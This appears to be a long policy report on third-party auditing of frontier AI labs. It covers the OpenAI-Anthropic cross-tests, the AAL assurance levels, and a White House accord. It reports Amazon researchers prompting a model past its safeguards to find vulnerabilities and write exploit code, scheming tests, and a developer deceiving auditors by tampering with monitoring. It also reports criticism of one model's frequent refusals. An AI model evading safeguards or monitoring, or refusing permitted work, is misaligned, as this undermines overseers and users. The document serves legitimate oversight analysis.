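| OpenAI | Scheming, in 13 staged situations | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best | OpenAI had developed almost all the situations against its own smaller models |

Anthropic's report is not entirely consistent about o4-mini. In the summary, Anthropic says that o3 and o4-mini were both at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but in the main text it says that o4-mini did worse on many measures, including misuse. The ranking also depended a good deal on the test, since o3 did no better than the Claude models when Anthropic used a second testing agent.

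Both companies also made mistakes that come from testing an unfamiliar model. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only setup that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues say the setup was almost certainly the cause. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked a polite redirection as a failure. When one prompt asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 gave lawful criteria for choosing tenants and reminded the user what the Fair Housing Act requires, but the grader scored the reply as a successful jailbreak. These grading errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

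Both mistakes could have happened without bad intent, and each company disclosed its own. Bowman and colleagues avoided precise comparisons because Anthropic had more access to and experience with its own models than OpenAI's. OpenAI also wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against sweeping claims.

### A canceled account and an abandoned deal

On August 1, between the tests and the publication of the results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access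 for benchmarking and safety tests.

The dispute exposed a weakness in reviews by rivals. The same query to a model can be part of a safety test or product research, and the company that owns the model decides how to classify it. A developer that disliked a rival's findings could therefore call the next round of tests a breach of its terms.

iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* quotes Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, hoping that mutual testing would become a "regular practice". Anthropic's own report was cooler. It expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organizing and require skill with unfamiliar models. It thought that publishing tests for anyone to use would scale better.

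The two companies returned to the idea in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the proposed contract would have been legally binding and that each side would have promised not to keep data from the tests. A Chinese news brief, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that lawyers discussed the deal earlier in the year and that it excluded unreleased models.

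Rai described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cited coverage saying that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", which fits The Information's headline better than Rai's account does. Ehsan guesses, plausibly, that lawyers on both sides saw an immediate commercial cost and only a diffuse benefit.

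In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, proposed giving competitors a week or two with each new model before its release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The government would step in only if a company failed to address a problem a rival had flagged. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they don't share unreleased models. Musk repeated the proposal in September and extended it to three or four Chinese companies. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he conceded the method was imperfect and said xAI's rivals had not accepted it.

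Musk's version would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, which came too late to affect any release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 before the results appeared. But early access would also give competitors a preview of the product.

### How far to trust a rival's verdict

Unlike a paid auditor, a rival has a reason to be harsh, since some customers who lose confidence in one developer will move to another. But when two companies review each other, each may be lenient in the hope that the other will be too.

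The 2025 exercise left room for the companies to be lenient with each other. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew that the other's report would appear on the same day. Nothing suggests that either company softened its findings as a favor, but readers of the published reports could not have detected it if one had.

Rival developers have an advantage in skill and resources. They have large collections of tests, the computing power to run them and daily experience with how models fail. A competitor may also keep looking for faults after a neutral reviewer would have stopped.

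The table uses the earlier calculation, in which the reader starts with a probability of 0.70 that a claim is sound. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Reviewer | Passes sound claims | Passes unsound claims | Probability of soundness after a clean opinion | After an adverse opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and neutral | 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Hostile rival that finds no extra faults | 60% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
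| Hostile rival that finds more faults | 60% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Rival that trades leniency | 99% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The table shows that praise from a competitor is especially good evidence only if the competitor is also better at finding real faults. Praise from a rival that merely invents objections is weaker evidence than praise from a neutral auditor, because the rival withholds praise from many sound claims without catching any more of the unsound ones. Criticism from a hostile rival does little to settle whether a claim is sound. Criticism from a rival that is usually lenient is strong evidence of a fault, though its praise means little.

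Readers rarely know which kind of rival wrote a review, but they can look for findings that went against the reviewer's interest. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was often as good as or better than Anthropic's own best models. OpenAI checked its grader's mistakes by hand and concluded that Claude resisted jailbreaks better than the scores indicated. Both findings helped a competitor, so they deserve more trust than the companies' criticisms of each other.

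Rivalry is a stronger reason to discount some of the criticisms than others. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on, so there is little reason to discount those findings. There is more reason to discount OpenAI's complaint that Claude's frequent refusals made it less useful. The refusal rate was measured, but how much it matters is subjective, and OpenAI was selling models that refused less. On one of the two tests, OpenAI's own data showed about the same ratio of right to wrong answers for o3 and Claude.

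Anyone with API access could also have rerun many of these tests, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. When a third party can repeat a measurement, the first reviewer's motives matter much less. But nobody outside the two companies could rerun the tests on an unreleased model, and Musk wants rivals to have the most influence before release.

### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

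In June 2026, a finding by Amazon, another AI developer, had much larger consequences. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, they used prompts to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

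Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns with the US government about Anthropic's AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of the models, and Anthropic disabled both.

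Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding, telling officials that the method was relatively simple, that other models could do the same and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the response was out of proportion. She says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether what the model had done counted as a failure, which fixed criteria would have settled in advance.

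Amazon had mixed motives because it develops its own models and competes with Anthropic, but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, that stake contributed $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. On balance, Amazon probably stood to lose from a shutdown of Anthropic's best model, so simple sabotage is an unconvincing explanation. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, drawing on Politico, reports that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

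The order came one day after Jassy reportedly raised the matter. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. A rival's warning had no legal force of its own, but the government acted on it before anyone had settled what it meant.

### Liability for a wrong finding

A developer can sue its auditor for breach of contract if the auditor doesn't do the agreed work, and for professional negligence if the work falls below the standard of a reasonably careful member of the profession. Courts can compare a financial auditor's work with detailed accounting standards, but AI auditing has no settled equivalent, so carelessness would be harder to prove. The contract may also cap the damages.

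A rival usually owes no professional duty to a company that has not hired it, so the developer under review would have to rely on the laws that govern competition. The Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, lets a business sue over a false or misleading factual claim about its products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The business does not have to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false, but it must show harm to its sales or commercial reputation, as the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014).

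Trade libel, a state-law claim over a false statement about a product, is harder to win. The plaintiff generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss.

American courts give scientific reports more legal protection than advertisements. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that reported lower death rates among infants given a competitor's drug. The competitor had sponsored the article. A federal appeals court rejected the false advertising claim, holding that such a claim cannot rest on conclusions drawn from honestly described data about a question scientists still dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI described their methods and limitations at length, which would have helped them in a similar case. A company that put one bad score for a rival's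 model into a sales presentation would run a greater legal risk.

The reviewed developer may also worry about what the rival learns. Ehsan points to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, because a tester collects the kind of material that distillation needs. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) forbids using secrets taken by improper means or in breach of confidence, but it does not treat reverse engineering as improper. A developer that wants to stop a rival from learning from a public model therefore depends heavily on contract terms, such as Anthropic's bans on reverse engineering and on training competing models. The abandoned 2026 deal's promise not to keep test data would have had a similar purpose.

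Antitrust law is a problem for competitors that cooperate, but not for an ordinary auditor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Publishing test results is unlikely to violate it. An agreement to keep quiet about each other's faults, or to hold back a model until a competitor approves it, would be much riskier, because developers compete on safety and release dates. A safety purpose is not a complete defense. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed antitrust liability for a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code.

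aicentral, a critic of cooperation between AI developers, notes that the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one when the article appeared. Clearer rules would help, since cautious lawyers may advise against even harmless joint tests.

Musk also said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag and the model then caused harm, because the warning would prove that the company knew of the danger. Ehsan argues that this risk discourages voluntary testing, because only the companies that take part receive such warnings. The argument is sound but incomplete, since a court can also hold a company responsible for dangers it did not know about but should have discovered.

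### The same mistake by three reviewers

Suppose a developer's model answers dangerous chemistry questions with harmless general information. A reviewer's automatic grader mistakes these answers for weapons instructions, much as OpenAI's grader misclassified the landlord answer. The reviewer reports that the model helps with chemical weapons in 20% of attempts, and a customer cancels a $5 million contract. The developer's options depend on who published the finding.

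| Reviewer | The developer's most likely claim | What it has to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Breach of contract or professional negligence | The auditor skipped agreed work or was careless | No settled standard of care; a possible cap on damages |
| Rival developer | False advertising | The rival used a false finding to promote its own model, and this cost the developer sales | A research report may not count as promotion |
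| Unpaid nonprofit | Trade libel | The nonprofit knew the finding was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and this caused a specific loss | An honest grading error is not enough |

The paid auditor may be the easiest to sue, because it promised to do the work with care. If the contract required the auditor to check a sample of the grader's decisions by hand and it did not, the developer has a good case. A rival that tested under a mutual agreement might also have broken its terms, for instance by publishing without showing the developer a draft. The customer that lost a supplier would have a weak claim against any of the three, except perhaps the auditor, if it wrote its report for customers.

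A nonprofit reviewer has the strongest legal protection. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), Bose sued the nonprofit publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a loudspeaker review that said the sound of instruments wandered "about the room". The trial court found the statement false, but Bose lost in the Supreme Court because it had not proved that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. California also lets defendants seek early dismissal of many lawsuits over speech on public issues, but it largely denies this protection to companies that make factual claims about a competitor's products to win customers. Even so, a small nonprofit may be unable to afford a lawsuit that it would eventually win, so it could drop a correct finding if threatened with one.

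All of these claims punish wrongful criticism. If the grader had instead missed real weapons instructions, the developer would not have wanted to sue, and a rival would have had little to fear from publishing the clean result. The law therefore gives a rival a reason to be careful before it criticizes, which offsets some of the temptation to be harsh, but hardly any reason to be careful before it praises.

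### Reviewers that become rivals

An evaluator can also become a competitor after developers have started to rely on it. Scale AI prepared training data for several leading developers and also tested and ranked their models. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work.

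Meta was Scale's largest shareholder, owning almost half of the company, but the stake gave it no formal control and did not let it dictate test results. It did give Meta an interest in bad scores for other developers, and it gave those developers a reason to withhold sensitive material from Scale. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter excludes evaluators that frontier developers own or govern, but it is unclear whether this covers a minority holding like Meta's. A limit on the size of a competitor's stake would be easier to apply.

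Shared investors create the opposite problem. Ehsan reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in one quarter of 2026. Microsoft would benefit if both companies passed each other's tests, whether or not they deserved to. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called testing between rivals "the smartest safety idea in months".

A consulting firm could become a competitor of the developer it assesses without any change of ownership. Accenture sells businesses help with Claude, so it has a reason to protect Claude's reputation. If Anthropic began selling the same kind of help while Accenture was assessing it, Anthropic would be taking Accenture's customers, and Accenture would also have a reason to damage Anthropic's reputation. A disclosure written at the start of the engagement would no longer describe Accenture's conflict of interest.

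## A proposed scale of assurance for AI audits

The outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI have ranged from a few weeks of tests through a public interface to almost three months inside a company. Readers can't tell these apart if they hear only that outsiders "audited" a developer. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how much evidence an auditor had and which errors the auditor could have missed. Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

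Homewood and colleagues had already designed a narrower review in 2025, which checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Brundage and Homewood are co-authors of both papers, so agreement between the two proposals is not independent support for either.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside examination with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, which include regulations and industry best practice, not only the developer's own policies. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

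The paper's main reason for auditing the whole company is to avoid the "abstraction error", which is drawing a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor may pass the public version of a model while staff use an internal version with broader permissions. The developer may loosen a filter or add a tool after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together. A developer may guard its product well but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

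The auditor therefore has to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a developer cannot account for a large share of its computing power, it may be hiding a model or may not know what its staff are running. Interviews and decision records show who can stop a release and whether anyone skips required steps. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because the agents were running in an internal test that an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered.

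### The four levels

The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assume large investments.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The leading developers, as a near-term goal |
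| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Early pilots at the leading developers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Later pilots, and eventually international agreements |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through an interface with more access than customers get, including several versions of the model, its written reasoning and the option to switch off filters. The auditor also reads some internal documents and interviews key staff, but largely relies on what the company says. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between policies and documents, but not abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, or anything the company conceals. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no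 evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1, the lowest level, and count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees are co-authors, so METR's staff helped classify METR's work, though the lowest level is not a favorable rating. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not consider AAL-1 work an audit at all.

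At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The auditor sees some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, and the developer's full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Interviews extend to security, policy and product staff. The auditor also reruns a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. An audit at this level can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results and gaps between policy and practice, but only in the areas the auditor samples, and only if the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. METR's autumn study of Anthropic was comparable to an AAL-2 audit in length and access to staff, but it measured the pace of research and did not test safeguards.

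At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone makes a case for leaving it out. The auditors have full access to the models and training data, and they may interview any relevant employee and watch major decisions being made. They can detect large undisclosed training runs by tracking computing power. They would catch most concealment, but could still miss a sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring. Someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI meets this description. For instance, Anthropic was able to drop one of METR's planned checks midway through the autumn study.

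At AAL-4, the auditors would assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. They would use logs that reveal tampering, hardware that proves what it has run, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams chosen independently of one another. The purpose is to give rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, enough confidence to rely on an AI safety agreement. The auditors could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

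The levels measure how certain a conclusion is, not how strict the standard is, so even an AAL-4 opinion could confirm compliance with an undemanding framework.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims, "Our safeguards for this model meet our framework." The framework requires every version of the model in use, including staff-only versions, to have filters that block requests for help with biological weapons.

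The table uses the earlier calculation, with a starting probability of 0.70 and auditors who pass 95% of sound claims. It assumes, generously, that auditors find every fault their level allows them to find. The shares of faults are illustrative.

| Level | What a clean opinion adds | Unsound claims that fail on this point | Probability that the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The filters on one version withstood standard attacks | 30% | 0.76 |
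| AAL-2 | The developer ran its tests as described, and customers get the version it tested | 40% | 0.88 |
| AAL-3 | No other version, including internal ones, lacks the filters | 20% | 0.96 |
| AAL-4 | The developer is not using sophisticated deception to hide such a version | 9% | Above 0.99 |

Even an AAL-4 audit misses the last 1% of unsound claims. An AAL-1 opinion raises the reader's confidence only a little, because 70% of the unsound claims fail for reasons an AAL-1 auditor cannot see. The step to AAL-2 helps most in this example because carelessness is the most common fault. A reader who distrusts the developer should trust an AAL-2 opinion less. If half of all unsound claims involved concealment that an AAL-2 auditor could not detect, an AAL-2 opinion would justify a probability of at most 0.82 that the claim is sound.

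### Independence and expiry dates

Under the proposal, a lead auditor may not own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit must disclose any they own. An audit firm must keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, which Accenture would find difficult given its joint business group with Anthropic. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. People who recently left a developer could advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

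The auditor, not the developer, would choose the methods and could widen the inquiry as problems emerged. The developer could correct factual errors, and the auditor would record the developer's objections. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the withheld information was unfavorable.

The proposal is weakest on who should pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues would prefer someone other than the developer to pay, and list options including insurers, business customers, a levy on the industry and a pool run by a regulator. They recommend none of these, citing a lack of evidence, and call for progress by the end of 2026.

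They also want a body like the PCAOB to accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. One suggested method is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like Gujarat's backchecks.

To keep findings current, auditors would check each part of a company about as often as it changes. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the model's settings and behavior. An opinion would lapse or drop to a lower level when something it depended on, such as the model version or the set of filters, changed materially.

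Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a material change. Opinions will lapse constantly if every update counts, but a developer that gets to decide can call an important update minor. Tools that detect changes in a model from its outputs might help, but researchers don't know how reliable they are.

### The narrower compliance review

Homewood and colleagues break a compliance review into separate choices, and suggest three packages.

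| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | The same, with an AI evaluator | The same, with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes and public statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and system logs |
| Test of compliance | The framework's text as it stands | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
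| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer fails | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it has fixed a few key areas | It delays some actions until it has fixed more areas |
| Timing | Whenever the developer likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Pairing the Big Four with evaluators such as METR makes sense because the Big Four know how to review compliance and keep secrets but know little about frontier AI, while the evaluators have the opposite strengths. The controls replace a vague promise with specific things to check. For example, if a framework says that a safety case must stay accurate after release, the reviewer could check whether two named employees monitor it and whether staff review the threats every quarter.

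The paper describes three expected benefits. Employees tend to follow rules more closely when they expect a review, and may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Boards and staff get a more reliable account of their own company. Outsiders, including rival developers, also get a more reliable account of the company. Some rivals decide how much risk to accept partly based on what competitors have released.

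The minimalist package would give outsiders few of these benefits. The developer would choose when the review took place, the public would learn only that it had happened, and the reviewer would not see how staff work in practice. The package would also provide less evidence than AAL-1, because the reviewer need not test a model. Homewood and colleagues consider it a realistic first step, but they say the same of the more ambitious package, which would be much more informative.

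Their design also includes a decision, made before the review, about what the developer will do if it fails the review, which the four levels lack. A developer that publicly promised to delay a release until it had fixed certain faults would give a non-binding opinion some force, at least for as long as it kept the promise.

### Objections to both proposals

The fees are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's planned spending on embedded evaluation would easily cover even AAL-3. The time required from senior staff and lawyers may be a greater burden, and Homewood and colleagues note that some costs stay the same however small the review. They suggest appointing one employee to deal with the reviewer and doing an internal review first. Brundage and colleagues hope that automation will lower costs but accept that a small start-up might abandon a product because it could not afford an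 audit. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, warns of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Matching the assurance level to the risk would reduce the problem, as long as small developers are not building the most dangerous models.

Leaks are a danger, since an auditor may see model weights or the weak points in a company's security. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Both papers recommend precautions from other industries, such as background checks, on-site reading rooms and splitting secrets among several people. But some precautions could weaken the audit, because a developer that logs every file an auditor opens can work out what the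 auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that the developer cannot observe, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried the technology only on small systems that no customer uses.

An audit can also reassure people falsely. Homewood and colleagues recommend hiring more than one reviewer and avoiding firms that sell the developer other services. They also argue that auditors will protect their reputations, but in Gujarat a reputation for leniency brought auditors work, which gives reason to doubt this. Their advice on vague frameworks is more convincing. They say developers should state what they will do under which conditions, and reviewers should list the promises that are too vague to judge.

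Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its level, its exclusions and its reasoning. This would help an insurer or a large customer, but nobody has to use the scale, and a developer can still advertise an "independent audit" without mentioning a level. Bogen adds that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Brundage and colleagues propose creating consequences elsewhere, for example by having governments require audits before buying AI for health care or defense, but they acknowledge that this would not affect a developer that sells nothing to governments.

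The shortage of auditors is the hardest objection to answer. At the end of 2025, specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess frontier AI. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. In response, Brundage proposes "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. The paper also proposes formal accreditation and extra training for academic researchers. According to the paper, the field could cover most developers at the lower levels.

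That seems plausible for AAL-1, but less so for the higher levels. Mixed teams combine skills but add few people who understand how developers train frontier models, and rules on shareholdings and recent employment exclude some of those who do. Brundage and colleagues recognize that if demand for audits grows faster than the supply of good auditors, firms may produce poor audits.

### AVERI and its funders

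AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched on the day the paper appeared. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its funders are:

- the organizations Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation and Sympatico Ventures
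- the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that specializes in AI
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Craig Falls
- current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives.

Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered free use of their models.

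The AI Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in the proposal. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper, which describes insurers as natural clients for auditors, and Brundage told Kahn that the company values audits as a check on compliance with standards it is writing itself. This interest is less worrying than a developer's because an insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to want strict audits. But that reason is weaker for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

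Brundage described the donors from AI companies as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. Some may also own shares in their employers, and an adverse opinion could reduce the value of those shares. These ties matter little for a published argument that anyone can check, but they would matter more in the pilot audits that Brundage says AVERI is planning with companies, because readers would have to trust AVERI's judgment about evidence they could not see.

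## The White House accord: a promise to hire auditors without a definition of one

Eight months after Brundage and colleagues published their scale, six companies promised the US government that outsiders would check their safety controls. The companies did not adopt that scale or any other. The promise does not specify who counts as an auditor, what an audit has to cover or when the auditor has to finish.

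### The text of the accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Leaders of Microsoft and Amazon also attended, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), a Danish news report, but neither company signed. Zuckerberg said the companies drew up the commitments themselves.

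The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent the models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
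- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended"
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and to make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that "over time" it might make sense to turn the four steps into law.

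National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that the accord is not legally binding and carries no penalties. It also reports that no federal agency supervises compliance, the government has no process for certifying it, and the text neither names auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test. When reporters asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

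The wording of the third commitment is also weaker than it may look. It allows an "evaluator" in place of an "auditor", so a company can comply by having someone test a model without giving an opinion against criteria. The question is also whether controls operate "as intended", which makes the company's own intentions the criteria. An outsider could truthfully confirm that a filter blocks everything its designers meant it to block, even if they had overlooked the most dangerous requests. This is the gap between compliance and adequacy that Homewood and colleagues describe.

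The outside auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them. The signatories say the four steps will give the public confidence in the technology, but people who never see the reports would have to base that confidence on the fact that an audit took place.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no dates. The signatories agreed on some on December 3, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in the White House statement.

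| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

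The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor on December 31 and receives its first report two years later will have met every deadline.

The deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have about 20 working days before the board committee is due to meet, and according to AEF-1, the evaluators' own code, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Most of the committees will therefore probably review compliance without a finished audit.

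According to CNA, the statement says the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This omits the accord's word "evaluator", which might suggest a stricter requirement, but monitoring is a job for the company's own staff, and an auditor who did it would later be reviewing its own work. "Hire" also implies that the developer pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, and leaves it unclear whether an unpaid reviewer such as METR would count.

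### Which companies have named an auditor

OpenAI appears to be the only signatory that has publicly linked named reviewers to the accord. When it announced its four embedded assessors in November, it wrote that their work would support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. thezvi finds this plausible because the accord demands much less than Altman had promised.

OpenAI calls the four "assessors", and their assignments cover particular models, tests and training runs. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI gives each of them different terms, including very different amounts of time and access. So it is unclear whether any of them is the "external auditor" that OpenAI agreed in December to hire.

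Anthropic has named several outside reviewers, including Accenture and METR, but it is unclear which, if any, the company regards as its auditor under the accord. It announced the Accenture partnership before the accord existed.

### Two audits that would both comply

Suppose two signatories, A and B, each claim that their safety controls work, and each hire a reviewer before the deadline.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
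|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A consulting firm that also sells services built on A's models | An accounting firm and a specialist evaluator, with no other business with B |
| Scope | Two filters on one public model | All the listed controls, including those on staff-only models |
| Work | Two weeks, using A's own tests | Five months, with staff interviews, system logs and new tests |
| Report | To A's board committee only | To B's board committee, with a public summary of findings and exclusions |

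Both companies have partnered with an outsider who assesses whether controls are operating as intended, so both have kept their promise. As in the earlier calculation, assume that a reader starts with a probability of 0.70 that the claim is sound, and that both companies' reviewers pass 95% of sound claims. If only a fifth of the possible faults are within A's scope and its reviewer misses half of those, a clean opinion raises the probability to 0.71. If nine-tenths are within B's scope and its reviewers miss a fifth of those, a clean opinion raises it to 0.89. These numbers are illustrative, but a customer who heard only that both companies had passed an independent audit could not tell the two results apart.

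Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, made the same objection in Fortune. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the companies promised independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business ties before work begins and an independent check on the quality of the assessors' work.

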